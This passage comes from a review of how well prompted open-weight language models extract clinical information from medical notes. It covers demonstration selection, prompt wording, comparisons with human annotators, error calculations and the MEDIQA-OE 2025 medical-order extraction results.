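The figures for the Fazekas score and splinter infarcts are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The figures for the two counts are plain accuracy.

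Demonstrations hardly changed how well the model extracted the Fazekas score, which radiologists write in a standard form and the model already handled well. For the number of microbleeds, any three demonstrations gave nearly the full gain. Most of the model's remaining errors came from confusing "none" with "not mentioned", so the demonstrations probably taught it the annotators' convention for the two. The choice of demonstrations mattered most for splinter infarcts, a local Dutch term for small streak-like infarcts. Only 16 of the 947 reports recorded any, so a random draw of three would seldom include such a report.

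Across all the clinical fields, every selection method except random choice beat the zero-shot prompt by a statistically significant margin. Word overlap also beat random choice, but there was no statistically significant difference between word overlap and the hand-picked set. The extra text added about 7% to the running time, which stayed under 30 seconds per report on two H100 GPUs.

Retrieval, however, requires a pool of labelled reports. Each split held about 470, so the best few-shot score depended on hundreds of them even though each prompt showed only three. A hospital that has labelled only a handful of notes can't do this, but it can still choose a varied fixed set of examples, which achieved much of the gain.

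Win and colleagues had an even larger pool, 7,446 labelled sentences from discharge summaries. They asked Llama-3-8B to find 18 types of entity, including brand names, generic names, tobacco use and the time of a test. For each input sentence, they used BioBERT to retrieve the most similar labelled sentences, either by comparing whole sentences or by comparing them word by word and averaging. The zero-shot prompt reached an F1 of 0.18. The few-shot prompts reached roughly 0.42 to 0.46, with the best result from six demonstrations chosen word by word. Demonstrations also reduced the share of items with a type outside the 18 allowed, from 7.75% to 1.67%. But the team tested no random or fixed demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from similarity and how much from having any demonstrations. The same model reached an F1 of 0.81 after fine-tuning.

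In two studies, the number of demonstrations had at most a small effect. Win and colleagues gained two or three points of F1 by going from three demonstrations to six, and nothing by going from six to ten. Vithanage, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, tried one to five fixed demonstrations with Llama-3.1-8B to find signs of frailty, malnutrition risks and agitation in dementia in nursing notes from 40 Australian aged-care homes. Three demonstrations did slightly better than the other numbers on every task, with accuracy of about 94%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

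The prompts in the aged-care study also included the entries closest to each note, retrieved from a small file that paired definitions and note passages with the correct labels. Raising the number of retrieved entries from one to five increased accuracy by 23% for frailty, 11% for malnutrition and 10% for agitation, while 10, 15 or 20 entries brought no further significant gain. Vithanage and colleagues suggest that the fixed demonstrations mainly showed the model the task and the format, while the retrieved entries showed it the different ways nurses describe the same problem, which fits the GPT-3 results. The absolute scores need some caution because the team built the frailty file from the same annotated dataset it used for testing, and any overlap would inflate them.

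The choice of code library had a larger effect than the number of demonstrations. The team ran the same design in LangChain and LlamaIndex, and with three demonstrations accuracy was 47% lower in LlamaIndex. They think the causes include how each library splits notes and assembles the prompt. Anyone who switches libraries should therefore retest the prompt, even if its wording is the same.

### How much the wording matters

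Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of prompt wording, giving 12 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 chief complaints from outpatient clinics in Wuhan. A chief complaint is a short statement of why the patient came, such as "fever for two days with diarrhoea". The models had to mark which of six symptoms were present. The team compared a "no-role" prompt, a "zero-shot" prompt with task instructions and output formatting, and a few-shot prompt. The first two have no demonstrations, so both are zero-shot in the usual sense, and they may differ by more than the role line. The table shows macro F1 for seven of the models.

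| Model | Zero-shot, no role | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting were small and inconsistent, and most pronounced in the small models. This is true on average, since adding demonstrations to the "zero-shot" prompt raised macro F1 by about 0.04 across the 12 models, with nine improving and three getting worse. But that average is of little use to a hospital that has already chosen a model. DeepSeek-R1-7B gained 0.34 from the "no-role" to the "zero-shot" prompt, while Gemma3-1B lost 0.32. The best result in the study, 0.89, came from Qwen3-8B with the plainest prompt, and the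 same model lost 0.11 with the longer instructions. The only safe way for a hospital to find the better prompt is to test both on labelled notes with the model it will use.

Wording changes can have large effects when they give the model information it lacks. Mouheb and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B translate the Dutch reports into English before zero-shot extraction. The model often translated the Dutch term for splinter infarcts as "small infarct", and balanced accuracy for that field fell from 66% to 37%. Adding one instruction on how to translate the term brought the field's accuracy back to 65% without affecting the other fields.

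The language of the prompt can also affect accuracy. Corso and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the Italian records of 711 lung-cancer patients. For smoking history, Italian prompts were more accurate than English ones, at 72% against 48% with zero-shot prompts and 82% against 59% with few-shot prompts. But for PD-L1, a tumour marker that guides immunotherapy, the zero-shot English prompt was more accurate than the Italian one, at 92% against 76%.

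The same study compared generic demonstrations with demonstrations taken from the hospital's own annotated records. For smoking history, with Italian prompts, accuracy rose from 72% zero-shot to 82% with generic demonstrations and 87% with the hospital's own. For the T stage, which describes the size and spread of the primary tumour, no prompt did much better than the others. Accuracy was 47% zero-shot, 39% with generic demonstrations and 48% with the hospital's own. Yet on 54 pathology reports, the models extracted the T stage perfectly on average with every prompt design. The difference seems to come from the documents, since clinic notes often leave the stage implicit and rewording the prompt does not make it explicit.

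Corso and colleagues also asked 26 clinicians to write the prompts: ten experienced oncologists, eight residents and eight final-year medical students. Using a common template, the clinicians wrote zero-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, then refined them with examples after seeing the results. The team measured how well outputs from different people's prompts agreed. They report that clinical expertise made the results more consistent, particularly among students who used annotated examples. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because several prompts can produce the same wrong T stage.

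Another option is to let the model write its own prompts. Chuang and colleagues did this with dental notes, which they could not send to an outside model. Each open-weight model wrote 20 candidate prompts for each of 19 fields, using 200 labelled notes. The model checked every candidate for clarity and completeness, revised it and tested it on labelled sentences, for up to five rounds. The team kept up to three prompts per field. They kept a sentence if more than half of these prompts flagged it, and the final output combined everything that any prompt extracted.

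Chuang and colleagues used several prompts per field because a single one was unreliable. When Qwen2.5-7B extracted with one self-written prompt per field, its micro F1 on 1,000 test notes varied from 0.534 to 0.657 between rounds of prompt writing. A gap of 0.1 between two models tested with one prompt each could therefore come from the prompts alone. With several prompts per field that included field descriptions and examples, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.740, but the study did not include a controlled test of how much of the gain came from combining prompts.

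Descriptions and examples accounted for most of the improvement from richer prompts. Showing the model its own errors and asking for a revision added little, and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell to 0.723. The best result without fine-tuning was 0.780, from Qwen2.5-14B with all of these components. This model took about seven hours to write the prompts. Gemma-3-12B ran for more than two days with scores near zero before the team stopped it.

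### One demonstration against reasoning in steps

Longer prompts can also ask the model to reason before it answers. Balachandran and colleagues tested this with MedGemma in the MEDIQA-OE 2025 shared task. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as the first challenge on extracting medical orders from doctor-patient conversations. The simplest design Balachandran and colleagues tested was a one-shot prompt, which gave one full transcript and its finished JSON, followed by the new transcript.

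The second design followed ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model looked for possible orders in the doctor's speech, drafted entries, checked them against a list of constraints, and repeated the cycle if it found a problem. The third design was an agent pipeline with four roles in sequence inside a single prompt. The first role listed possible orders and reasons, the second paired them, the third wrote the JSON, and the fourth checked it against the transcript.

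The score is the mean of four measures: word overlap for the description and for the reason, and F1 for the order type and for the supporting turns.

| Model and data | One-shot | ReAct | Agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, development set | 0.436 | 0.277 | 0.111 |
| MedGemma 27B, test set | 0.549 | 0.370 | not reported |

The one-shot prompt scored highest with both model sizes, though some of the reported scores are less certain than that ranking. For the agent pipeline with the 4B model, the paper reports a score of 0.488 for identifying the supporting turns in its text but 0.123 in its table. Only the lower figure is consistent with the reported average of 0.111. The 27B one-shot entry officially scored 50.9 out of 100, while the team reported 0.549 (54.9 on the same scale), and the paper does not explain the difference. That difference is much smaller than the gap between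 one-shot and ReAct.

Balachandran and colleagues attribute the result to "analytical over-processing". In the intermediate steps, the models sometimes invented links between parts of the conversation or misread clinical details, and the errors carried through to the answer. This explanation is plausible, especially for the 4B model, but the designs differed in more than the amount of reasoning. The ReAct prompt also limited descriptions and reasons to 20 words and capped the number of orders, and either limit could have lowered its score.

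Balachandran and colleagues caution that they used hand-annotated transcripts of mock consultations. Automatic transcripts of real consultations contain recognition errors and interruptions, and the team thinks explicit reasoning might help a model make sense of them, but did not test this.

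## When prompting alone is accurate enough

A prompted model is accurate enough when its errors do little harm in the hospital's intended use, so the same score can be enough for one project and far too low for another.

A researcher building a cohort, such as every patient with a blood clot in the lungs over ten years, can use the model as a filter and have people read the notes it flags. The readers remove the false positives, but nobody sees the patients the model missed, so recall matters most. If nobody reads the flagged notes, precision matters as much as recall. The pattern of errors also matters. Missing 5% of cases at random makes the cohort slightly smaller, but missing mostly mild cases makes the disease look more severe than it is.

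Surveillance needs counts, such as the number of severe complications each month, so mistakes about individual patients matter less, provided the hospital has measured the error rates and they stay the same from month to month.

A doctor may treat a patient based on a record with a wrong dose or a missing allergy. Unless the model fills in every field correctly in nearly every record, a clinician has to check each one, and the model saves time only if checking a record is quicker than typing it.

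### Comparison with a second annotator

A fair standard for any of these uses is how well a second person does the same job. Mouheb and colleagues measured this on 100 of their Dutch brain MRI reports. Two trained final-year medical students labelled each report independently and settled their differences with a neuroradiologist. The team scored each student, and Llama 3.1 70B with a zero-shot prompt, against the agreed labels.

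| | Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazekas score | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall brain atrophy | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Atrophy of the occipital lobe | 61% | 98% | 94% |
| Abnormality on diffusion-weighted images | 91% | 76% | 92% |
| Splinter infarcts present | 68% | 83% | 95% |
| Number of infarcts | 66% | 87% | 86% |
| Number of microbleeds | 85% | 89% | 92% |

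The table reports plain accuracy for the two counts and balanced accuracy for the other rows. The model matched the students on the Fazekas score and beat one of them on diffusion-weighted images. It did significantly worse than both students on three of the 24 clinical fields: occipital atrophy, splinter infarcts and infarcts in the cerebellum. The comparison slightly favours the students because the agreed labels were derived from their own.

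A model can match a second annotator and still not be accurate enough. The students got the number of infarcts wrong in about one in seven reports, an error rate that might be acceptable in a study of thousands of patients but not in an individual patient's record.

### Whole records, rare conditions and small tests

Published scores usually describe single fields in a test set, and three short calculations show what they imply for a hospital's own notes.

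Exact-match accuracy, the share of records with every field right, can be low even when accuracy on each field is high. If a schema has five fields, each is right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, 86% of records are fully right (0.97 to the fifth power). The share is much lower for longer schemas. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120B sorted German radiology reports into templates and filled them in, using a zero-shot prompt. Five radiology residents reviewed 920 of the results and left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged, but only 7.6% of the X-ray reports and 25.6% of the CT reports needed no change in any field.

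Errors in that study clustered in certain reports. The CT reports had about 36 fields each, and 92% of the fields were unchanged. If the errors had been independent, only about 5% of the reports would have needed no edits, but about 25% needed none. Many of the edits were probably small, because the corrected text stayed very close in meaning to the model's, and the residents flagged content the source didn't support in only 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. The output looks usable for research, but a hospital that wanted exact records would have to edit about three in four CT reports.

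The second calculation concerns rare conditions. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95% specificity, the share of notes without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged. If 2% of patients have the condition, 1,000 notes divide like this:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |

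Of the 67 flags, 18 are correct, a precision of about 27%. Better recall would barely improve precision, but raising specificity to 99.5% would cut the false flags from 49 to about 5 and lift precision to 79%.

The same model might still serve for surveillance, because a hospital that knows both error rates can work back to the true share of patients:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

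Here that gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 2%. However, the correction is sensitive to small changes in specificity. If a new note template lowered specificity from 95% to 94% and nobody noticed, the corrected figure would rise to about 3.2% even though the patients had not changed.

The third calculation is about the size of the test. If a model gets 95 of 100 test reports right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Those limits come from the Wilson interval, where p is the share right, n is the number of reports and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

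(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a system gets 950 of 1,000 reports right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 93.5% to 96.2%. The interval is much wider with few reports. Puttkammer and colleagues' system correctly rejected 18 of 19 reports that fitted no template, which is also about 95%, but the interval runs from 75% to 99%. For recall, the sample size is the number of true cases, so a test on 400 notes that contain nine cases of a condition measures recall on only nine cases.

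### Pulmonary embolism reports

Prompting alone has succeeded most clearly at extracting information from CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff et al., 2026) used 2,923 reports from a radiology service that covers 14 hospitals in the Heidelberg region. Radiologists wrote them all in one template with 14 fields, such as clot location and signs of strain on the right side of the heart. Software pasted the finished template into a word processor, where the radiologists could still change the wording, so a rule-based program that looked for the exact permitted phrases failed on 769 of the 40,922 fields.

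The team gave 18 open-weight models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters, a zero-shot prompt that defined each field and listed the permitted answers. A JSON schema fixed the field names and data types. Eight radiologists did the same job by choosing from drop-down lists.

| Method | F1 | Fields right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 99.5% |
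| Falcon3-10B, zero-shot | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (closed), zero-shot | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| Rules first, open-weight model for failures (median of 18 models) | 0.99 | 99.8% |

Falcon3-10B had a higher F1 than the radiologists but got the same share of fields right. The radiologists were also doing clerical work, copying values from finished text rather than interpreting images, so the result does not measure diagnostic skill.

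In the rules-first workflow, the program kept every field that matched a permitted phrase, and a model processed only the 420 reports with at least one field that did not match. This cut model calls by 85.6%. An open-weight model alone took a median of 8.1 hours to process the whole set, compared with 1.2 hours for the rules-first workflow and a projected 32 hours for one radiologist.

The scoring favored the combined system. The reference labels were the rules' output wherever that output was valid, and two senior radiologists corrected only the failures. The combined system passed the valid fields through unchanged, so it could not lose points on them. To check for hidden errors, the team compared 400 of these fields with the radiologists' labels and found no mistakes. When a test of n items finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 0.75% here. The rules were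 therefore a sound reference, but the combined system's small lead over a model alone partly reflects the study's design.

### Heart and lung symptoms

Free-text notes leave more room for error than templates. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) looked for symptoms such as cough, chest pain and heart murmurs in MTSamples, a public collection of transcribed medical notes. A nurse and a clinical informatician labelled the notes and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The team used Llama 3.3 70B and 93 notes to develop prompts that contained instructions but no demonstrations.

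| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot, development notes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Plus a list of symptom codes and a rule to skip denied symptoms | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Plus a rule to extract only what the note states | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Separate steps for extraction and for matching to codes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Plus a filter that deletes answers with words such as "possible" or "implied" | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

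The model found most symptoms from the start, and nearly all the later gains came from removing false ones. The largest gain came when Bai and colleagues split the task into two steps and ran them separately. Splitting the work into roles had made MedGemma worse on medical orders, but the MedGemma team put every role into a single prompt. When Bai and colleagues introduced the split, they also added definitions of "symptom" and "sign" and a rule to ignore numerical examination results, so the split may not account for all of that gain.

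On 500 new notes, the average F1 per note was 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.97 for gpt-oss-120B. These figures are much too flattering. Only 69 of the notes contained a heart or lung symptom, and a note with no symptoms counted as perfect if the model returned nothing. When Bai and colleagues pooled the symptoms across all notes, the scores fell:

| 500 test notes, zero-shot | Precision | Recall | F1 | Notes fully right |
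|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 90.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 95.4% |

The last column also needs a baseline, because a program that never returned any symptom would have got 431 of the 500 notes (86%) fully right.

gpt-oss-120B is accurate enough to select a research cohort, perhaps with a spot check. More than a third of the symptoms Llama 3.3 70B extracted were wrong, so someone would have to review its output. Both recall figures are based on only about 92 true symptoms, so the plausible range for gpt-oss-120B's recall is roughly 79% to 92%. The notes are also public, so either model may have been trained on them.

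### 46 models and 29 conditions

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a much broader test, with mixed results. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, they used 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from MIMIC. They asked 46 models whether each patient had each of 29 conditions, from hypertension to liver disease. Each question was a separate zero-shot prompt, worded the same for all models. The scores below pool all the conditions.

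| Model, zero-shot | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.724 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (closed) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.634 |

The best open-weight models did as well as these closed ones. But about three in ten of Llama 3.3 70B's flags were false, and it missed a quarter of the true conditions. A researcher could use that output to choose which notes to read first, but it is not accurate enough to define a cohort by itself.

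It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the models. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the MIMIC notes, with a senior radiologist spot-checking. No second person labelled the same notes independently, so the study cannot compare the models' scores with a second annotator's. The best Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT models all scored between 0.70 and 0.73, possibly because errors or disputable choices in the labels limited their scores. For example, the prompt did not specify whether to count past conditions. The scores also exclude questions that a model failed to answer, which mainly affects four older models.

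Scores varied widely by condition. For hypertension, the average F1 was 0.77 across the Llama models and 0.80 across the Qwen models, against 0.93 for both Claude and GPT. For drug abuse, the averages were 0.12 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, against 0.77 for Claude and 0.76 for GPT. Only nine of the 380 patients (2.4%) had a record of drug abuse, so even with a modest false-positive rate, false flags far outnumber true ones, as in the calculation above.

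The open-weight averages include very small models that flag nearly everyone, and they do not show how Llama 3.3 70B did on drug abuse. Rarity alone does not explain the low scores, since Claude and GPT made no errors on HIV, which only 12 patients had. They probably did well because clinicians write HIV in only a few unmistakable ways.

### The Lausanne tests

Xu and colleagues tested their six models, which had 8 to 24 billion parameters, on three extraction tasks in French. For the first, they added two sentences, placed far apart, to half of 500 discharge letters. One said that a dinosaur is called Jackson and the other that Jackson is purple, and the model had to give the dinosaur's colour. For the second, the model had to find 12 kinds of side effect of cancer immunotherapy in 400 oncology letters. The third was the search for identifiers, in which the fine-tuned CamemBERT reached a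 reported 0.94.

| F1, zero-shot | Planted fact | Immunotherapy side effects | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Phi4 14B | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Meditron3 8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The planted-fact test shows that most of these models can search a letter of up to 3,000 words and connect two sentences. It shows little about clinical extraction, because the planted fact, about a purple dinosaur, is unlike anything else in a discharge letter. To extract the side effects of immunotherapy, a model has to judge the cause as well as find the words, since a letter may mention diabetes or joint pain that has nothing to do with the treatment. The best score for any model was 0.67 for inflammation of the pancreas but 0.09 for joint and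 other rheumatological problems.

The identifier results are odder, with five of the six models scoring zero on names while Mistral-Small reached 0.84. No model scored above 0.06 on telephone numbers, although these follow a regular pattern and CamemBERT found them perfectly. Scores this low suggest that the models misunderstood the categories or the format, not that they were unable to recognize a telephone number. Xu and colleagues think demonstrations could help substantially, but they did not test any. These results rule out zero-shot prompting for de-identification, since a missed name can expose a patient.

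### Labels, wording and layout

With zero-shot prompting, Falcon3-10B scored 0.98 on the embolism reports and 0.23 on immunotherapy side effects. The task affected scores more than the choice of model did.

Most fields in the embolism schema had a short list of permitted answers, which suits prompting, but a closed list is not enough on its own. In *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models*, Marchal, Janes and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using few-shot prompts and a closed list of 85 labels relevant to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The best model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, reached a micro F1 of 0.378, well below the 0.593 of simple text-matching rules. It was fully right on 44% of the passages, while five models that found nothing were fully right on 45.5%, because those passages contained none of the labels.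 The passages came from only three patients, so the exact ranking means little, but the models clearly performed poorly.

Much larger models also do poorly when they must choose from a long list of closely related labels. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested models on published case reports annotated with 113 entity types. Some types differ only in whether a finding belongs to the patient or to someone else, or whether the text affirms or denies it. Even with relaxed matching, the best zero-shot F1 was 0.337, from MedGemma 27B, compared with about 0.84 for two fine-tuned BERT models. Constrained decoding, which forced valid JSON and valid labels, changed the score by at most 0.014 in the seven models that did not write out their reasoning first. The models were producing valid labels but attaching them to the wrong text, probably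 because a list of label names does not convey the annotators' conventions.

Models also do better when the note states a fact outright. Among the heart and lung symptoms, gpt-oss-120B scored 1.00 on cough and 0.96 on abnormal breathing but 0.73 on abnormal blood pressure, where it sometimes drew conclusions from the readings. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at a Brazilian university hospital. Their prompt listed synonyms and example phrases for each condition but did not include a complete note with its answers. Qwen-32B reached a balanced accuracy of 1.00 for seizures and for breathlessness, but 0.88 for pain. Llama 8B scored 0.53 for pain, barely better than guessing.

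A hospital whose reports follow templates can also expect more accurate results from prompting than one whose doctors dictate freely. The embolism template put each fact in a predictable place, so the model only had to translate slightly altered wording back into the permitted answers. In the German archive, gpt-oss-120B first had to choose the right template for each report from 150 options. It chose the best one for 83% of reports on a single body region but found the full correct set of templates for only 30% of reports that covered several.

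### Model size, language and age

Larger models improve accuracy up to a size that depends on the task. The table gives zero-shot F1 scores for two generations of Qwen models, one from each of the large studies above.

| Parameters | About 0.5B | About 1.6B | 3–4B | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism reports, Qwen3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | not tested |
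| 29 conditions, Qwen 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In both rows, most of the gain comes by 7 or 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on one ordinary GPU. On the 29 conditions, the Llama 3.1 models kept improving beyond that size, from 0.63 at 8 billion parameters to 0.71 at 70 billion, but reached only 0.715 at 405 billion.

Larger models improve mainly in precision, the share of flagged conditions that are actually present. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from all 42 open-weight models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the odds that a flagged condition was present by about 3.6, but raised the odds of finding a true condition by only about 6%. If half of a small model's flags are right, a model ten times its size would get about 78% right. That is an average over a wide range of sizes, and the gain levels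 off among larger models. Qwen 2.5 had a precision of 0.81 at 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Newer models improved in the same way, with higher precision and somewhat lower recall. The F1 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 0.37 in its first generation to 0.66 in version 2.5, as precision rose from 0.25 to 0.73 and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.61. The 72-billion-parameter version changed little, going from 0.69 to 0.72 in version 2 and then to 0.68. A hospital that replaces an old small model with a new small one may see a large improvement, but it should retest recall, especially if it uses the model to find patients for a cohort.

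The effect of language is harder to isolate, because the studies in different languages also used different tasks and model sizes. The weak French results came from models of 24 billion parameters or fewer. In Portuguese, Qwen-32B averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on cardiology notes and 0.91 on infectious disease notes, while Llama 8B averaged 0.76 and 0.84. These scores are probably too high, because the team revised both its prompts and its reference labels after comparing them with the models' answers. The team also added patients until each condition had at least 20 positive cases, so the scores are little help in estimating precision where a condition is rare.

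The best evidence that language doesn't have to be the obstacle comes from Rotterdam, where translating the Dutch reports into English with Llama 3.1 70B left most scores about the same. For Italian, *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) reports zero-shot baselines for two 27-billion-parameter models on 132 items. The team expects demonstrations and fine-tuning to close much of the remaining gap, particularly for rare items and numerical values.

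Most of this evidence concerns models released in 2024 and 2025. The newest open-weight models the NIH team tested were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, and its closed models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are older than those in the Essen study. The Lausanne team's newest model was a January 2025 version of Mistral-Small. The embolism study included Qwen3, and the studies of symptoms and of German radiology reports used gpt-oss-120B. Both models were released in 2025.

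Only Han and colleagues tested an open-weight model from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.300 on the Japanese case reports with a zero-shot prompt, below the 0.319 of Gemma 3 27B, which is a year older. Qwen ran on different software from most of the other models, which may account for this small gap. The fine-tuned BERT models scored about 0.84, a difference far too large to come from the software.

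## A test case: extracting medical orders from consultations

Most of the studies above used their own notes, fields and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from the model, the prompt or an easier task. The MedGemma results above come from the MEDIQA-OE 2025 shared task, in which several teams ran different models on the same documents. The organisers, Corbeil and colleagues at Microsoft, scored every team's results the same way.

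### The transcripts and the orders

The consultations are mock ones, 207 from ACI-Bench and 57 from PriMock57, a set of primary care conversations. The organisers put 64 in a training set that teams could draw demonstrations from, 100 in a development set for trying out prompts, and 100 in the test set that decided the ranking. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, Karim and Uzuner (2025) counted an average of 102 speaker turns per test consultation, with the doctor producing about 69% of the text.

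Medically trained annotators recorded each order as a doctor would enter it in the patient's record after the visit. Agreement between annotators was 0.768. In the organisers' example, a doctor tells a patient with heart failure that he wants to put him on Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid. The annotated order has four fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | medication |
| Description | lasix 40 milligrams a day |
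| Reason | shortness of breath acute heart failure exacerbation |
| Provenance | turns 126 and 127 |

Provenance is the list of speaker turns that support the order. In the same consultation, the doctor tells the patient to continue omeprazole for reflux. The annotators left omeprazole out of the orders because the patient already had the prescription and the doctor did not explicitly renew it. A model without that rule could easily list it as an order.

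The development set contains 255 orders: 117 for medication, 71 for lab tests, 41 for follow-up and 26 for imaging. About a fifth of the annotated orders have no reason.

### How the scoring works

The scoring program first pairs the predicted orders in each consultation with the true ones, choosing the pairs whose descriptions share the most words. An unpaired predicted order lowers precision, and an unpaired true order lowers recall. The F1 score of this pairing, called the match score, does not measure whether the fields are right.

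The program then compares the fields within each pair. It marks the type as right or wrong. For provenance, it compares the two sets of turn numbers. If the model outputs turn 100 and the annotators listed turns 98 and 100, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Descriptions and reasons are free text, so the program scores them with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share. In one development consultation, the annotators gave the reason for a blood test as "significantly elevated white blood cell count of 23,000". Karim and Uzuner's model answered "to check white blood cell count". Four of its six words are in the annotators' text, which has eight words:

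precision = 4/6 = 0.67

recall = 4/8 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

The model also gave the reason "to review lab results" for a test with the same annotated reason. This answer shares no words with the annotation, so it scores 0. Neither answer mentions that the count was high, which is the actual reason for the test. A hypothetical answer with the opposite meaning, "significantly reduced white blood cell count of 2,000", would share six of its eight words with the annotation and score 0.75. ROUGE-1 is therefore a rough guide to whether a reason is clinically right.

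Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, the paper that introduced the dataset, explain how the program combines the pairs:

precision = sum of the pairs' precisions / number of predicted orders

recall = sum of the pairs' recalls / number of true orders

Suppose a consultation has three true orders and a model returns two, each paired with a true order. One description is perfect, and the other is "blood work" where the annotators wrote "blood white blood cells two to three weeks", a real error from Karim and Uzuner's development set. The second pair has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/8. Overall precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, recall is (1 + 0.125)/3 = 0.375, and the description score is 0.50. The match score is 0.80, since the model found two of the three orders and invented none. No field can score higher than the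 match score, because a missed or invented order counts against every field.

The match score does not count towards the final score, the mean of the four field scores, which the organisers give out of 100.

### The ranking

The table gives the test scores of the six ranked teams and of two baselines that the organisers ran themselves.

| Model and team | Prompt | Match | Description | Reason | Type | Provenance | Mean |
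|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed), WangLab | Zero-shot, detailed rules | 81.8 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed), silver_shaw | One-shot, detailed rules | 76.4 | 64.1 | 41.3 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, MISo KeaneBeanz | Two-shot | 73.4 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 53.4 |
| MedGemma 27B, EXL Health AI Lab | One-shot | 67.7 | 54.5 | 30.5 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
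| Llama 4 Scout, MasonNLP | One-shot | 55.5 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o (closed), baseline | One-shot, simple | 63.6 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 59.3 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| MediPhi 3.8B, baseline | One-shot, simple | 43.3 | 25.8 | 19.5 | 39.6 | 13.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3.2B, HerTrials | One-shot | 31.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

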